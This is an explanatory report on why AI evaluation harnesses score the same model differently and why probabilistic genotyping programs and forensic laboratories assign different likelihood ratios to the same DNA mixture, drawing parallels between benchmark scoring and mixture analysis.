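# Why evaluation harnesses disagree about the same AI model, and what DNA mixture analysis teaches about it

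## What are evaluation harnesses and DNA mixture programs?

An evaluation harness is software that runs a test on an AI model and turns the model's output into a score. Changing the harness can change the score considerably. On CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether a model can reproduce the results of scientific papers, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in one setup and 78% in another, according to the pages *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* and *Claude Code* of Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard. A DNA mixture program estimates how strongly a sample containing several people's DNA supports or counts against the conclusion that a particular person contributed to it. *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA* (Thompson, 2023) describes a federal criminal case in which two such programs analyzed the same item. Both results supported the conclusion that the person had not contributed,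 but one program gave a likelihood ratio of 24 and the other gave 1.2 million or more.

Forensic scientists have studied their version of this problem for about two decades, while comparable work on AI models is recent. *DNA Mixture Interpretation* (Butler, Iyer and colleagues, 2024), a review for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reports that laboratories reach the same result when they analyse a good sample from one person. But several interlaboratory studies, in which many laboratories analyse the same samples and researchers compare the results, found a wide range of interpretations for mixtures.

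### From a test question to a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. MMLU, a well-known benchmark, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. One question is how glucose gets into a muscle cell. It has four options, and the correct answer is the first, a family of protein transporters.

The harness first puts the question into a prompt, the text that the model receives. Evaluators usually put five solved questions before each MMLU question to show the model the expected form of answer. Even simple tests have no standard prompt wording. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, compared the prompts in four software libraries for GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. One library's prompt ends by suggesting that the model think step by step, two require the response to end with a line in a set format,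 and the fourth asks only for the letter of the chosen option.

The prompt then has to reach the model, often through a company that hosts it and answers requests over the internet. Some hosts do this better than others. When Epoch AI ran the same models through different hosts, some hosts returned empty or truncated answers, and some cut off the output at a lower limit than they advertised. Epoch AI counted technical errors as wrong answers in that experiment, but in its regular benchmarking it resolves nearly all of them before publishing a score.

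A language model produces an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the sampling settings determine how the software picks one. If the temperature setting is zero, the software picks the most probable token. Higher temperatures make less probable tokens more likely to be picked, so the same question can get a different answer each time. The default temperatures in the four libraries range from 0 to 1.

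The glucose question needs no tools, but many newer benchmarks set tasks that take a model dozens of steps. In SWE-bench Verified, the model has to fix 500 problems that users reported in open-source Python software. For such tasks, the software around the model runs in a loop. It sends the model the task and a list of tools, carries out the command the model requests, adds the result to the conversation, shortens the conversation when it grows too long, and stops when the model finishes or hits a limit. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) counts each of these operations as a harness decision, and therefore treats each score as the joint product of a model and a harness.

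Next comes answer extraction, the conversion of raw output into something that a rule can mark right or wrong. For multiple choice, the harness can let the model write and then search the text for a letter. It can also skip the writing and compare the probabilities that the model gives to A, B, C and D. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* illustrates the difference with a model whose most probable next word is "Zygote", which is not among the options, while the correct letter ranks highest of the four. The model gains the point under the second method and loses it under the first. (Differences of this sort, together with small ones in the prompts, moved the MMLU score of one 2023 model by 15 points.)

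The harness scores the extracted answer by comparing it with the correct one. For code, it runs tests. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a repair on SWE-bench Verified passes only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking the others. For free text, a second language model often does the grading. The judge is the model or rule that decides whether an output counts as a success. Epoch AI notes that the choice of judging model can have a sizable effect on the score.

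The last step is averaging. The usual score is the number of passes divided by the total number of attempts, which is the number of tasks times the number of runs. On GPQA-Diamond, a single question moves a one-run score by half a percentage point, and evaluators commonly average 8 to 32 runs. Anthropic describes two other ways to summarize the same results. One counts a task as solved if at least one of several attempts succeeds, and the other requires all of them to succeed. If a model has a 75% chance of passing on each of three attempts, the first gives 98% and the second 42%.

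### Benchmark, harness and scaffold

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, distinguishes two kinds of software. An "evaluation harness" runs tests from end to end, supplying the tasks, recording the steps, grading the outputs and adding up the results. An "agent harness (or scaffold)" lets a model act as an agent by passing it inputs, handling its tool calls and returning results.

Many recent papers don't make this distinction and use "harness" for both. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) applies the word to the instructions, tools and conversation management around a coding model, and mentions that part of the literature calls this a scaffold. According to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026), "scaffold" first meant what developers assemble before the model starts work, and "agent harness" is increasingly the name for the entire layer around the model.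 Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) instead uses "scaffolding" for the instructions and tools the model works from, and "harness" for the loop that runs it. One of its contributors had asked about the two terms after a machine learning conference that spring, having heard many differing explanations.

In this report, *harness* means all the software that runs a benchmark on a model and turns the model's output into a score. *Scaffold* means the part of a harness that lets a model act as an agent: its tools, instructions, memory and stopping rules. A multiple-choice test needs a harness but no scaffold. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, is a scaffold by this definition, although Liu and Han call it a harness.

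The CORE-Bench scores came from different scaffolds. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with CORE-Agent, 33% with a general-purpose scaffold from the leaderboard's own team, and 78% with Claude Code. *CORE-Bench Hard* reports that Claude Code did drastically better than the scaffold the team had used, especially after the team corrected some grading errors by hand. The judge's errors had therefore affected the scores too, and a reader could not tell from the scores alone how much of the difference came from the scaffold and how much from the judge.

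Elicitation is an evaluator's effort to get a model's best performance. It conflicts with comparability. Epoch AI considers one standard scaffold usually good enough for comparing models, but holds that finding out what the best models can do requires the leading products. A rerun, a term from Liu and Han, repeats an evaluation with the same model, harness, tasks and settings to measure how much a score varies by chance.

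### From a DNA sample to a likelihood ratio

A forensic laboratory typically starts with a swab of a surface or object and extracts the DNA from the cells on it. If those cells came from two or more people, the sample is a DNA mixture. Once the DNA is out of the cells, nobody can physically sort it by person, so analysts have to infer whose DNA is in the mixture.

The laboratory examines about twenty places in the genome, each called a locus, where a short DNA sequence repeats a number of times that varies from person to person. Each variant is called an allele and is named for its number of repeats. A person has two alleles at each locus, one from each parent. This pair is the person's genotype at that locus, for example 12,13, or 12,12 if both parents passed on the same allele.

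The next step is amplification, a chemical reaction that makes millions of copies of the chosen stretches and labels them with fluorescent dyes. An instrument separates the copies by length and draws a chart of peaks. A peak's position identifies the allele, and its height roughly reflects how much copied DNA the instrument detected.

Some peaks are not alleles. The copying process sometimes slips and produces "stutter", a smaller peak typically one repeat away from the real one, and every instrument has background noise. To exclude the noise, a laboratory sets an analytical threshold, the signal height below which it ignores a peak. Drop-out occurs when a contributor's allele doesn't appear in the data, either because its peak falls below the threshold or because too few of its molecules were copied.

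An analyst then estimates the number of contributors. Five different alleles at one locus require at least three people, since each person has at most two. The estimate becomes less certain as the number of contributors rises, because people share common alleles and a stutter peak can look like the allele of someone who left little DNA.

The data and the analyst's estimate go into a probabilistic genotyping program, software that models a DNA mixture and assigns a likelihood ratio. The program works through the combinations of genotypes that could have produced the chart and weights each by how well it accounts for the peaks. Continuous programs, such as STRmix, EuroForMix and TrueAllele, use peak heights. Discrete programs, such as LRmix and Lab Retriever, use only which alleles are present, and allow for drop-out. People still make several of the choices that affect the result. The analyst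 chooses the number of contributors and the hypotheses to compare, and the laboratory chooses the population data from which the program takes allele frequencies.

### What a likelihood ratio means

The likelihood ratio (LR) compares how well two hypotheses predict the data:

LR = P(data | H1) / P(data | H2)

P(data | H1) is the probability of the DNA data if H1 is true. H1 is normally the hypothesis that the person of interest contributed to the sample, and H2 the hypothesis that an unknown, unrelated person did instead. An LR above 1 favours H1, and one below 1 favours H2.

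In an invented example, a clean sample from a single contributor has alleles 12 and 13 at one locus, and so does the suspect. If the suspect left the DNA, the laboratory would certainly see this pair, so the top of the fraction is 1. If allele 12 makes up 10% of the alleles in the population and allele 13 makes up 20%, a random person has the pair with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.04. The 2 is there because either parent could have supplied either allele. The LR is 1 / 0.04 = 25. If four more loci each give 25, and the loci are independent, the LRs multiply to 25⁵, or about 9.8 million.

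For a mixture of N people, H1 becomes "the person of interest and N − 1 unknown people" and H2 becomes "N unknown people". Many genotype combinations G could now lie behind the data, and each half of the fraction is a sum over them:

P(data | H) = Σ P(data | G) × P(G | H)

The first factor comes from the program's model of how genotypes turn into peaks, and the second from the hypothesis and the allele frequencies.

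LRs range from tiny fractions to many billions, so they are easier to write as log10(LR), the power of ten that gives the number. An LR of 1,000 becomes 3, an LR of 1 becomes 0, and an LR of 1/1,000 becomes −3. Multiplying LRs means adding their logarithms, so the five loci in the example contribute 1.4 each and 7.0 together. One unit on this scale is a factor of ten, or one order of magnitude. The results from Thompson's two programs differed by at least 4.7 units.

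An LR is easy to misread as the probability that the suspect left the DNA. Butler and colleagues repeat the standard warning that the probability that an animal has four legs if it is a cow is very different from the probability that it is a cow if it has four legs. To get the odds on H1, a court has to multiply the LR by the odds based on the other evidence. If those odds were one to a million, the LR of 9.8 million would raise them to about ten to one.

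### Why mixtures are harder

When a sample contains only one person's DNA, an analyst can read the genotype at each locus from a good chart, and the choice of program hardly matters. *DNA Mixture Deconvolution*, a 2026 review, reports that STRmix and EuroForMix agreed to four significant figures on such samples. On mixtures, their LRs generally differed by less than a factor of ten, so one could still be several times the other.

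Amplification is less reliable when a contributor left little DNA. A visible bloodstain can hold thousands of cells, while a touched object may carry only tens. With so few molecules in the reaction, which ones are copied well is a matter of chance. An allele may "drop out", or a stray one may "drop in", so a laboratory that analyses the same weak mixture twice can get two different charts.

Unequal contributions create a different ambiguity. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one person's DNA gives a peak 2,000 units high, with stutter of about 8%, or 160 units. A second person who left far less DNA might have a real allele at exactly the stutter position, with a height of 150. An analyst could not tell from the chart alone whether that person is there. Equal contributions can also be ambiguous, because four peaks of similar height from two people can pair up into genotypes in three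 ways. A moderate imbalance would have helped to show which alleles belong together.

Difficult samples like these have become more common as methods have grown more sensitive. According to the review *Developments in forensic DNA analysis*, laboratories now recover mixed profiles from handled objects, often with many contributors and no one whose presence the analyst can assume.

### The two chains side by side

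| DNA mixture analysis | AI evaluation | Shared role |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | Model | The thing under examination |
| Analytical threshold | Answer extraction | Decides which raw output counts |
| Probabilistic genotyping program | Harness | Turns output into a number |
| Laboratory | Evaluator | Chooses the settings and reports the result |
| Repeat analysis of the same sample | Rerun | Exposes variation due to chance |
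| Likelihood ratio | Benchmark score | The reported number |

These pairings need to be tested by checking whether the causes of disagreement in one field have counterparts in the other, and whether the remedies carry over. Both fields can create ground truth, which is a correct answer known in advance because someone made the sample or the task with it. A laboratory can mix DNA from known people in known proportions, and a benchmark's developers can write the answer key. The comparison is inexact in places, because a genotyping program starts only after the measurement is over, whereas a harness also produces the output it scores.

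## Why do two DNA programs disagree about the same mixture?

Two programs can assign different likelihood ratios to the same sample because they receive different data from it, or because they model the same data differently. Thompson found both causes in a federal case involving STRmix and TrueAllele. The developers of both programs have since published replies in which they attribute the disagreement mostly to differences in the data.

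### The federal drug case

Prosecutors had charged a man in California with possessing drugs. At his request, a laboratory tested two drug packages for DNA. The dispute is about one of them, a plastic bag with very little DNA on the outside. STRmix gave an LR of 24 in favour of the hypothesis that he had not contributed to the mixture. TrueAllele gave an LR of between 1.2 million and 16.7 million in favour of the same hypothesis, depending on which population's allele frequencies it used. With contribution as H1, the log10 LR is −1.4 for STRmix and −6.1 to −7.2 for TrueAllele.

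Both results favoured the defendant, but they could have led a court to different conclusions. Suppose the other evidence put the odds that he contributed at 100 to 1. An LR of 1/24 would lower the odds to about 4 to 1, so he would still probably be a contributor. An LR of 1/1.2 million would lower them to 1 to 12,000.

The prosecution tried to keep the DNA evidence out of court. This led to a Daubert hearing, in which a US judge considers whether expert evidence is reliable enough to admit. Kalafut, Curran and colleagues knew of no earlier case in which prosecutors had tried to suppress results from this kind of software (*Comments arising from "Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA"*, 2023). The judge never ruled on whether the evidence was admissible, and there was no trial. Perlin, Butt and Wilson (2024) write in their *Commentary on* Thompson's article that the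 prosecutor dropped the more serious possession charge because of the DNA evidence, and that the court accepted a plea agreement in March 2023.

All the main commentators had some connection to the case or the programs. Thompson had advised the prosecution, although he writes in *Response to False Statements Posted on SSRN by Mark Perlin* (2023) that he never testified or prepared a report. Mark Perlin invented TrueAllele and runs Cybergenetics, the company that sells it. John Buckleton, who wrote the other reply with Kalafut, helped develop STRmix.

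### Thompson's explanation and the replies

Thompson examined the results locus by locus. He attributed the difference to the analytical thresholds, the modelling parameters and methods, the mixture ratios, and what he called an ad hoc procedure TrueAllele used to assign likelihood ratios at some loci.

The laboratory's threshold for STRmix was 40 rfu (relative fluorescence units, the unit of peak height), while TrueAllele used peaks down to about 10 rfu. As a result, STRmix received 24 peaks at 14 loci and TrueAllele received 210 peaks at 21 loci. Perlin and colleagues attribute the gap between the programs' results to this difference. STRmix had an average of 1.7 peaks at each of its 14 loci, and they consider three or four the minimum for an informative analysis of a two-person mixture.

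They give the same answer on mixture ratios. A program uses the ratio to work out which peaks belong together. In their view, STRmix had too few peaks to estimate the ratio at all. They add that Thompson compared the ratios at only a few loci, where the DNA fragments were short and had suffered little degradation. (Degradation is the breakdown of DNA, which weakens the signal from long fragments first.)

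The ad hoc procedure concerns genotypes that a program finds almost impossible. TrueAllele gives a probability to each genotype that a contributor might have. By Bayes' rule, the LR for a suspect with a particular genotype is then

LR = P(genotype | data) / P(genotype)

where the bottom of the fraction is the genotype's frequency in the population. If the top is zero at one locus, the total LR is zero, however well the suspect fits everywhere else. A floor under the LR prevents this, but the choice of floor then affects the result.

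Thompson suggested that TrueAllele's floor was ad hoc, and discussed why the program would assign zero probability to two genotypes, one at locus D1 and one at D22. Perlin and colleagues replied that the probabilities were 0.00022 and 0.00018, and that the floor came from a validation study of drop-out. Such small probabilities can still have a large effect. If a suspect had a genotype with a probability of 0.00022, and 2% (an invented figure) of the population shared it, the LR at that one locus would be about 1/90, which is stronger than the entire STRmix result.

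Both replies also object to how Thompson compared the programs' genotype figures directly. STRmix reports the probability of the data given a genotype, while TrueAllele reports the probability of a genotype given the data. Anyone comparing the two has to convert one into the other first.

### Rerunning the program on the same bag

Both groups reran STRmix on the bag's data with different settings. Perlin and colleagues tried ten thresholds from 0 to 90 rfu. Kalafut and colleagues used 25 rfu, about as low as they were willing to go with that version, and also tried assuming three contributors instead of two.

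| Analysis | Threshold (rfu) | LR in favour of non-contribution |
|---|---|---|
| STRmix, reported in the case | 40 | 24 |
| TrueAllele, reported in the case | about 10 | 1.2 to 16.7 million |
| STRmix, Perlin and colleagues | 90 | 3.35 |
| STRmix, Perlin and colleagues | 20 | 30.5 million |
| STRmix, Perlin and colleagues | 10 | 4.8 million |
| STRmix, two contributors, Kalafut and colleagues | 25 | about 125,000 |
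| STRmix, three contributors, Kalafut and colleagues | 25 | 20 |
| STRmix, three contributors, Kalafut and colleagues | 10 | 4 |

Lowering the threshold from 40 to 10 rfu changed the STRmix result by a factor of 200,000 and brought it into TrueAllele's range, which is good evidence that the threshold caused most of the gap between the programs. But between 20 and 10 rfu, the number of peaks rose from 38 to 54 while the LR fell from 30.5 million to 4.8 million. That doesn't fit Perlin and colleagues' summary that more data gave more information. Even at 10 rfu, STRmix had only about a quarter as many peaks as TrueAllele, so the two programs produced similar results from quite different inputs.

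The data at 25 rfu help explain why the result was so sensitive. Between 25 and 40 rfu there are eleven extra alleles, of which four fit the defendant and seven do not. Two loci, with LRs of 0.022 and 0.031, account for much of the overall LR. Their product is about 1/1,500, while all the other loci combined contribute a factor of about 1/85.

The assumed number of contributors mattered even more. At 10 rfu, the LR was 4.8 million in Perlin and colleagues' rerun and 4 when Kalafut and colleagues assumed three people, though the two groups' other settings may also have differed. An extra unknown person can account for peaks that don't fit the defendant, which weakens the evidence that he didn't contribute. Kalafut and colleagues saw no sign of a third person in the data. They ran the analysis to show that an unneeded contributor pushes the LR towards 1.

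A reporting convention also affected the figure of 24. STRmix calculates a range of LRs, and the analyst's report gave only the lower bound. That is the cautious choice when an LR is above 1, but when the LR is below 1, as Thompson pointed out, the lower bound is the most extreme value in the range. Kalafut and colleagues also give an LR of 0.11 (about 1/9) for the case. They don't explain how it relates to 1/24, but it may be the central estimate. Reporting the upper bound would have widened the gap with TrueAllele.

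Thompson recommends that analysts who use STRmix on weak samples repeat the analysis at several thresholds and report any significant differences between the LRs. Kalafut and colleagues strongly disagree, arguing that laboratories set the threshold when they validate their instrument, and set it well above the noise because accepting a false peak usually does more harm than missing a real one. An analyst who tries several thresholds in a live case gets several LRs and no way to tell which is best. The analyst would also be tempted to pick the most convenient one, a practice they call "LR shopping".

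Thompson and his critics agree that samples from known people can show whether a lower threshold makes a program more accurate. The objection about shopping applies mainly to an analyst who chooses a threshold after seeing the results, and is much weaker against a check that the laboratory plans in advance and reports regardless of the outcome.

### How one missing peak changes the answer

A simplified example shows why thresholds matter so much. A sample contains DNA from a victim and one other person. At one locus, the victim has alleles A and B, and the suspect has alleles A and C. Each of the three alleles has a frequency of 10% in the population.

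Suppose first that the threshold is low and the chart shows A, B and C. If the suspect is the second person, these are exactly the expected peaks, so the probability of the data is 1. If an unknown person is the second contributor, that person must have a C and nothing outside A, B and C. The possible genotypes are AC, BC and CC, with probabilities 0.02, 0.02 and 0.01. They add up to 0.05, so

LR = 1 / 0.05 = 20

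Now suppose the threshold is higher and the peak for C falls below it. The chart then shows only A and B, and the victim's DNA alone can account for both. The program allows for drop-out by giving each of the second person's alleles a 50% chance of disappearing. If the suspect is the second person, his C must have dropped out, which has probability 0.5. Whether his A dropped out makes no difference, because the victim's A is there anyway.

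An unknown person could have any genotype, as long as every allele other than A and B dropped out. Each of the person's two alleles is A or B with probability 0.2, and is something else that dropped out with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The probability of the data is therefore (0.2 + 0.4)² = 0.36, and

LR = 0.5 / 0.36 ≈ 1.4

Over ten independent loci like this one, the low threshold gives 20¹⁰, or about 10¹³, and the high threshold gives about 27. Both calculations are right for the data they use.

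The example leaves out peak heights and doesn't correct for shared ancestry within a population. It also allows for drop-out only in the second calculation. With a 50% chance of drop-out in both, the first LR falls from 20 to 8 per locus, or about a billion over ten loci, which is still far more than 27.

A hidden peak can also be evidence that the suspect did not contribute, so changing the threshold can reverse the direction of the evidence. Suppose the low threshold reveals a fourth allele, D, instead of C. Neither the victim nor the suspect has a D, so they cannot be the only two contributors and the LR is zero. (A real program would allow for a stray allele and give a very small number rather than zero.) At the high threshold D is invisible and the LR is again 1.4, which slightly favours the suspect having contributed.

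### The Hillary case

This kind of reversal may have happened in *New York v. Hillary*, a murder case that ended in an acquittal. The sample came from the fingernails of the victim's left hand. Kalafut and colleagues put the STRmix result at about 300,000 in favour of the defendant having contributed. They also quote a 2014 email in which Perlin reported that TrueAllele had found no statistical support for a match. At best, the loci for and against a match cancelled out to a log10(LR) near zero, and most runs gave a clearly negative total. Perlin wrote that if the defendant had contributed at all, his share was 1% to 5%.

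Cybergenetics has since claimed that the threshold caused the difference, saying that STRmix included the defendant at 50 rfu and excluded him at 30 rfu. The company sells TrueAllele, the competing program, so it has an interest in this explanation. However, Kalafut and colleagues also consider TrueAllele's lower threshold a plausible reason for any difference.

*TrueAllele® and STRmix™* (Orozco, 2023), a master's thesis comparing the two programs, reports that in this case STRmix excluded the defendant and TrueAllele was inconclusive. This contradicts the figure of 300,000, although the thesis could be describing a run at the lower threshold.

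### Different models of the same data

Programs can also disagree when given the same peaks. EuroForMix and STRmix are a good pair for studying this because both use peak heights and both have been compared many times. They agree on ordinary samples from one person, so their differences on mixtures must come from how they handle the added uncertainty.

Each program has to deal with quantities that nobody knows exactly, such as each person's share of the DNA and how much peak heights vary by chance. In its usual mode, EuroForMix looks for the values that fit the data best. It does this once under H1 and again under H2:

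LR = P(data | H1, best values for H1) / P(data | H2, best values for H2)

STRmix instead averages over many plausible values, and gives more weight to those that fit both the data and the laboratory's past experience.

Suppose, for example, that peak heights vary normally with probability 0.95 and wildly with probability 0.05. The suspect did not contribute, and his genotype fits the peaks only if they vary wildly. Under H1, the probability of the data is 0.001 with normal variation and 0.4 with wild variation. Under H2, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.3. Dividing the highest probability under H1 by the highest under H2 gives 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, which is almost neutral. Averaging each hypothesis over both kinds of variation, weighted by how likely they are, gives 0.021 / 0.49, or about 1/23. The second ratio is lower because it takes into account that the wild variation H1 needs is unlikely,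 which the first ratio ignores.

In *A diagnosis of the primary difference between EuroForMix and STRmix*, Buckleton, Susik and colleagues (2023) argue that this explains most of the disagreement between the two programs about non-contributors. When non-contributors were tested, EuroForMix's estimate of peak-height variation was up to 3.34 times larger under H1 than under H2. Buckleton and colleagues also counted misleading results, meaning LRs above 1, in an earlier comparison's 31,912 tests of non-contributors. EuroForMix gave 2,266 (about 7%) and STRmix gave 111 (0.3%). Most of these LRs were below 10. The programs differed little in LRs above 100,000, with three for EuroForMix and four for STRmix.

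The largest difference came from a mock case that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) designed to be difficult. Four people contributed equal amounts of DNA, but they had at most four different alleles between them at each locus, so the sample looked like a mixture from three people. The test included a fictitious person whose genotype combined alleles from the real contributors. EuroForMix gave this person a log10(LR) of 6.2, and STRmix gave −9.2. EuroForMix fitted the fictitious person under H1 by estimating three equal shares of DNA, while its estimate under H2 was close to 2:1:0. In the other four mock cases, the two programs' LRs for real contributors were within a factor of ten of each other.

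Buckleton and colleagues include developers of STRmix, so they have a stake in this argument. They do have supporting evidence from a third program, which one of them developed. It uses nearly the same biological model as STRmix but searches through the possibilities differently, and it gave the fictitious person −8.7. They also acknowledge that EuroForMix's flexibility protects against excluding a real contributor because of a faulty input file or a rare genetic anomaly.

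Smaller modelling choices matter too. EuroForMix uses one stutter proportion for all peaks, while STRmix lets it vary by allele and also allows some loci to amplify better than others. The programs assign different frequencies to rare alleles. *A comparison of likelihood ratios obtained from EuroForMix and STRmix™* (Cheng, Bleka and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an allele missing from a database of 361 people. STRmix assigns it a frequency of 0.0002 and EuroForMix 0.0069, about 35 times as much. Without a correction for shared ancestry, differences of this kind changed the LR for a single-person sample by three orders of magnitude.

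### How often programs disagree

Butler and colleagues' review for NIST (2024) summarises 20 studies that compared programs. Many of the early ones used only a few samples and included discrete programs, which ignore peak heights. In one 2014 test with a three-person hypothesis, two discrete programs gave log10(LR)s of about 9 and a third gave 4. In a 2018 comparison of five programs, the continuous programs always gave higher LRs than the discrete ones, but differed from each other by three to four orders of magnitude.

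In one of the larger studies that followed, Cheng and colleagues ran EuroForMix and STRmix on 129 mixtures of two to four people from PROVEDIt, a public collection of DNA profiles from known people. Developers of both programs took part. For real contributors without rare alleles, the two programs' LRs were within a factor of 100 of each other 84% of the time.

*Examining performance and likelihood ratios for two likelihood ratio systems* (Riman, Iyer and Vallone, 2021) tested the same two programs on 428 PROVEDIt mixtures, using 1,279 contributors and as many non-contributors. The programs were similarly good at telling the two groups apart, but they sometimes gave the same person LRs in different verbal categories (phrases such as "strong support" that experts use in court). This happened more often when a person had left little DNA or the mixture had more contributors.

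*A tale of two PG systems* (2024), by Susan Greenspoon and colleagues at Virginia's Department of Forensic Sciences, is the main study comparing STRmix and TrueAllele. They made 48 mock casework mixtures of two to four people and compared 152 pairs of LRs. NIST reports that 79 pairs (52%) differed by no more than two orders of magnitude, 33 (22%) by two to four, and 40 (26%) by four or more. But only 14 differences (9%) were likely to change the conclusion about a person. Many of the others involved LRs between 1/1,000 and 1,000, a range the researchers treated as inconclusive.

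The largest gap in that study came from a four-person mixture in which a minor contributor's DNA had degraded. The NIST review describes the gap once as 14 orders of magnitude, with log10(LR)s of −7.1 and 6.1, and once as 15, with −8 and 7. The first pair is actually 13.2 orders of magnitude apart. In both versions, TrueAllele's result strongly supported exclusion and STRmix's strongly supported inclusion. Greenspoon and colleagues traced the difference to how the programs model stutter and treat missing alleles.

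A gap of similar size can be harmless. *Internal Validation of MaSTR™ Probabilistic Genotyping Software* (Adamowicz, Rambo and Clarke, 2022) compared a newer program, MaSTR, with EuroForMix on 27 mixtures. For one three-person mixture, MaSTR gave an LR of 5.8 × 10²⁸ and EuroForMix gave 6.6 × 10¹⁶. These LRs are 12 orders of magnitude apart, but either would be overwhelming evidence. The practical effect of a disagreement therefore depends on how close the LRs are to 1 as well as how far apart they are.

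For her thesis, Orozco took 36 mixtures of two to five people that the Kern Regional Crime Laboratory in California had used to validate TrueAllele, and ran them through two versions of STRmix. Her main finding, which could easily mislead, was that the programs showed no statistically significant difference for known contributors. She did not run the same test for people who had not contributed, because the data were unsuitable.

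Her test compared average LRs. If TrueAllele gives a much higher LR for one person and STRmix for another, the differences can cancel out and the averages can look the same. Of 360 individual comparisons, 76 led to different conclusions across the programs and versions, with LRs differing by up to 12.3 orders of magnitude. Usually one result was inconclusive and the other was not. Outright errors were rare. Neither program wrongly included anyone, but each version of STRmix excluded one real contributor.

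Her results also fit the threshold explanation. In the mixture with the weakest signal, which had four contributors, TrueAllele correctly included three people and STRmix included none. For five-person mixtures, TrueAllele reached the correct conclusion in 50 of 90 comparisons, against 27 for the newer version of STRmix.

In its *Authors response* (2023), a German expert group calls for very careful interpretation of LRs below a million, since little data exists on how far models differ. According to Buckleton and colleagues, another reason for this advice was the group's finding that four programs differed by four orders of magnitude on the same samples. But Buckleton and colleagues warn that a laboratory that doesn't report low LRs may withhold a result such as 1/24 or 1/1,000, which can help someone under false suspicion.

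### Finding errors by comparing programs

Sometimes a disagreement reveals a mistake. When Cheng and colleagues investigated five large differences between EuroForMix and STRmix, they found a coding error in how EuroForMix handled stutter. They also examined several cases where STRmix had excluded a real contributor, each because of a single locus. In some, the instrument had failed to separate two alleles that differed in length by one unit of DNA. In others, STRmix, run with default settings, had not allowed for drop-out.

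In an earlier comparison, published in 2015, Bright and colleagues found that Lab Retriever calculated its population correction differently from LRmix and STRmix. They could trace the discrepancy to this one part of the calculation because they had started with artificial profiles for which they could work out the expected LR by hand.

Comparisons can also expose mistakes in the study itself. Riman and colleagues used input files that another program had already cleaned. Buckleton and colleagues object that the cleaning removed stutter peaks that both programs need and left in others that the tested version of EuroForMix could not model. Two later studies used the same files and had the same problem. Riman and colleagues had disclosed some of these limitations and published their data, so others could check and rerun individual samples.

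Agreement between two programs is most informative when they are supposed to implement the same model. In a 2016 test, EuroForMix and a program called DNAmixtures gave log LRs that were identical to 11 decimal places, which makes an ordinary programming error in either one unlikely. The match cannot show that the shared model is right, because both programs would reproduce any mistake in it. To check the model, Buckleton and colleagues argue, researchers have to test each program on samples whose contributors they know.

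## Why do laboratories disagree, even with the same program?

Two laboratories can run the same program on the same sample and report different LRs, because people make several decisions before the program starts. An analyst decides whether the sample is good enough to interpret, how many people contributed to it and which hypotheses to compare. The laboratory has already chosen its thresholds and other settings. In one exercise, participants using LRmix on the same mixture reported LRs from 2,600 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴, a spread of 11 orders of magnitude. *A Review of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems* attributes this mainly to human decisions, such as the probabilities of drop-out and drop-in that each participant entered.

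NIST ran two of the earlier interlaboratory studies, MIX05 in 2005 and MIX13 in 2013. *NIST interlaboratory studies involving DNA mixtures (MIX13)* reports large variation in interpretations between and within the US and Canadian laboratories that took part. But nearly all the older studies tested methods that predate probabilistic genotyping, as *DNAmix 2021* points out, so they provide little evidence about current practice.

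That paper is part of a larger study, also named DNAmix 2021, by the research organisation Noblis and the forensic company Bode Technology. In one part, 134 participants from 67 laboratories made 2,272 assessments of 29 mixtures. In the other, 106 participants from 52 laboratories gave 765 responses comparing eight of those mixtures, each with a person of interest. The researchers made the mixtures from real people's DNA and sent laboratories the charts as data files, in four versions to suit their different chemistry. The study therefore doesn't measure any disagreement that arises when laboratories turn a swab into a chart.

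### Deciding whether to interpret the sample

A laboratory that judges a mixture unsuitable reports no LR at all. *Variation in Assessments of Suitability and Number of Contributors for DNA Mixtures* (Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues, 2023) found that two laboratories following their normal procedures agreed about suitability 66% of the time, compared with 86% for two participants from the same laboratory. No mixture got a unanimous verdict. Even the two-person mixtures, which all contained very little DNA, had rejection rates of 19% to 38%.

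Most of this disagreement came from laboratory policy. Of the 86 laboratories that answered a questionnaire, 50 interpret mixtures of up to four people, 12 stop at three and 12 go up to five. The minimum amount of DNA they require ranges from zero to 0.24 nanograms (billionths of a gram). The strictest of these limits would rule out 19 of the 29 mixtures.

There is no correct answer about whether a mixture is suitable for analysis, but a laboratory's decision affects its apparent error rate. Four laboratories rejected every mixture they assessed, so they could not make a mistake about who was in one. A fair comparison of error rates would have to show how many mixtures each laboratory rejected.

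Rejecting a mixture as unsuitable can also hurt a suspect. Of the 86 laboratories, 71 do not let an analyst call a mixture suitable for excluding people but unsuitable for including them. If these laboratories reject a mixture, they don't report an exclusion even when the suspect's DNA plainly doesn't fit. The Texas Forensic Science Commission, which reviews complaints about forensic work, has recommended checking unsuitable mixtures for exclusions anyway.

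### Counting the contributors

Unlike suitability, the number of contributors has a known answer in this study. Laboratories following their normal procedures got it right 79% of the time. They were wrong in 25% of cases when they gave an exact number and in 8% when they gave a range or a minimum. The scoring was lenient on minimums, since "at least three" was treated as a range of three to eight.

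Nearly all the overestimates were for mixtures of two or three people, and all the underestimates were for mixtures of four or five. Stutter can make a small mixture appear to include an extra person, and shared alleles can hide a person in a large mixture.

A single peak can mislead many analysts. More than half of the answers for one two-person mixture were wrong. In one of the mixture's four versions, the stutter peak at the locus D8S1179 was unusually high. Of the answers that relied mainly on that locus, 73% were wrong.

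Laboratories therefore tend to make the same mistakes. Overall, 21% of the estimates were wrong. When one laboratory was wrong about a mixture, the chance of error rose to 31% for another laboratory and 64% for a second participant from the same laboratory. A colleague's agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both people see the same misleading peak and follow the same rules.

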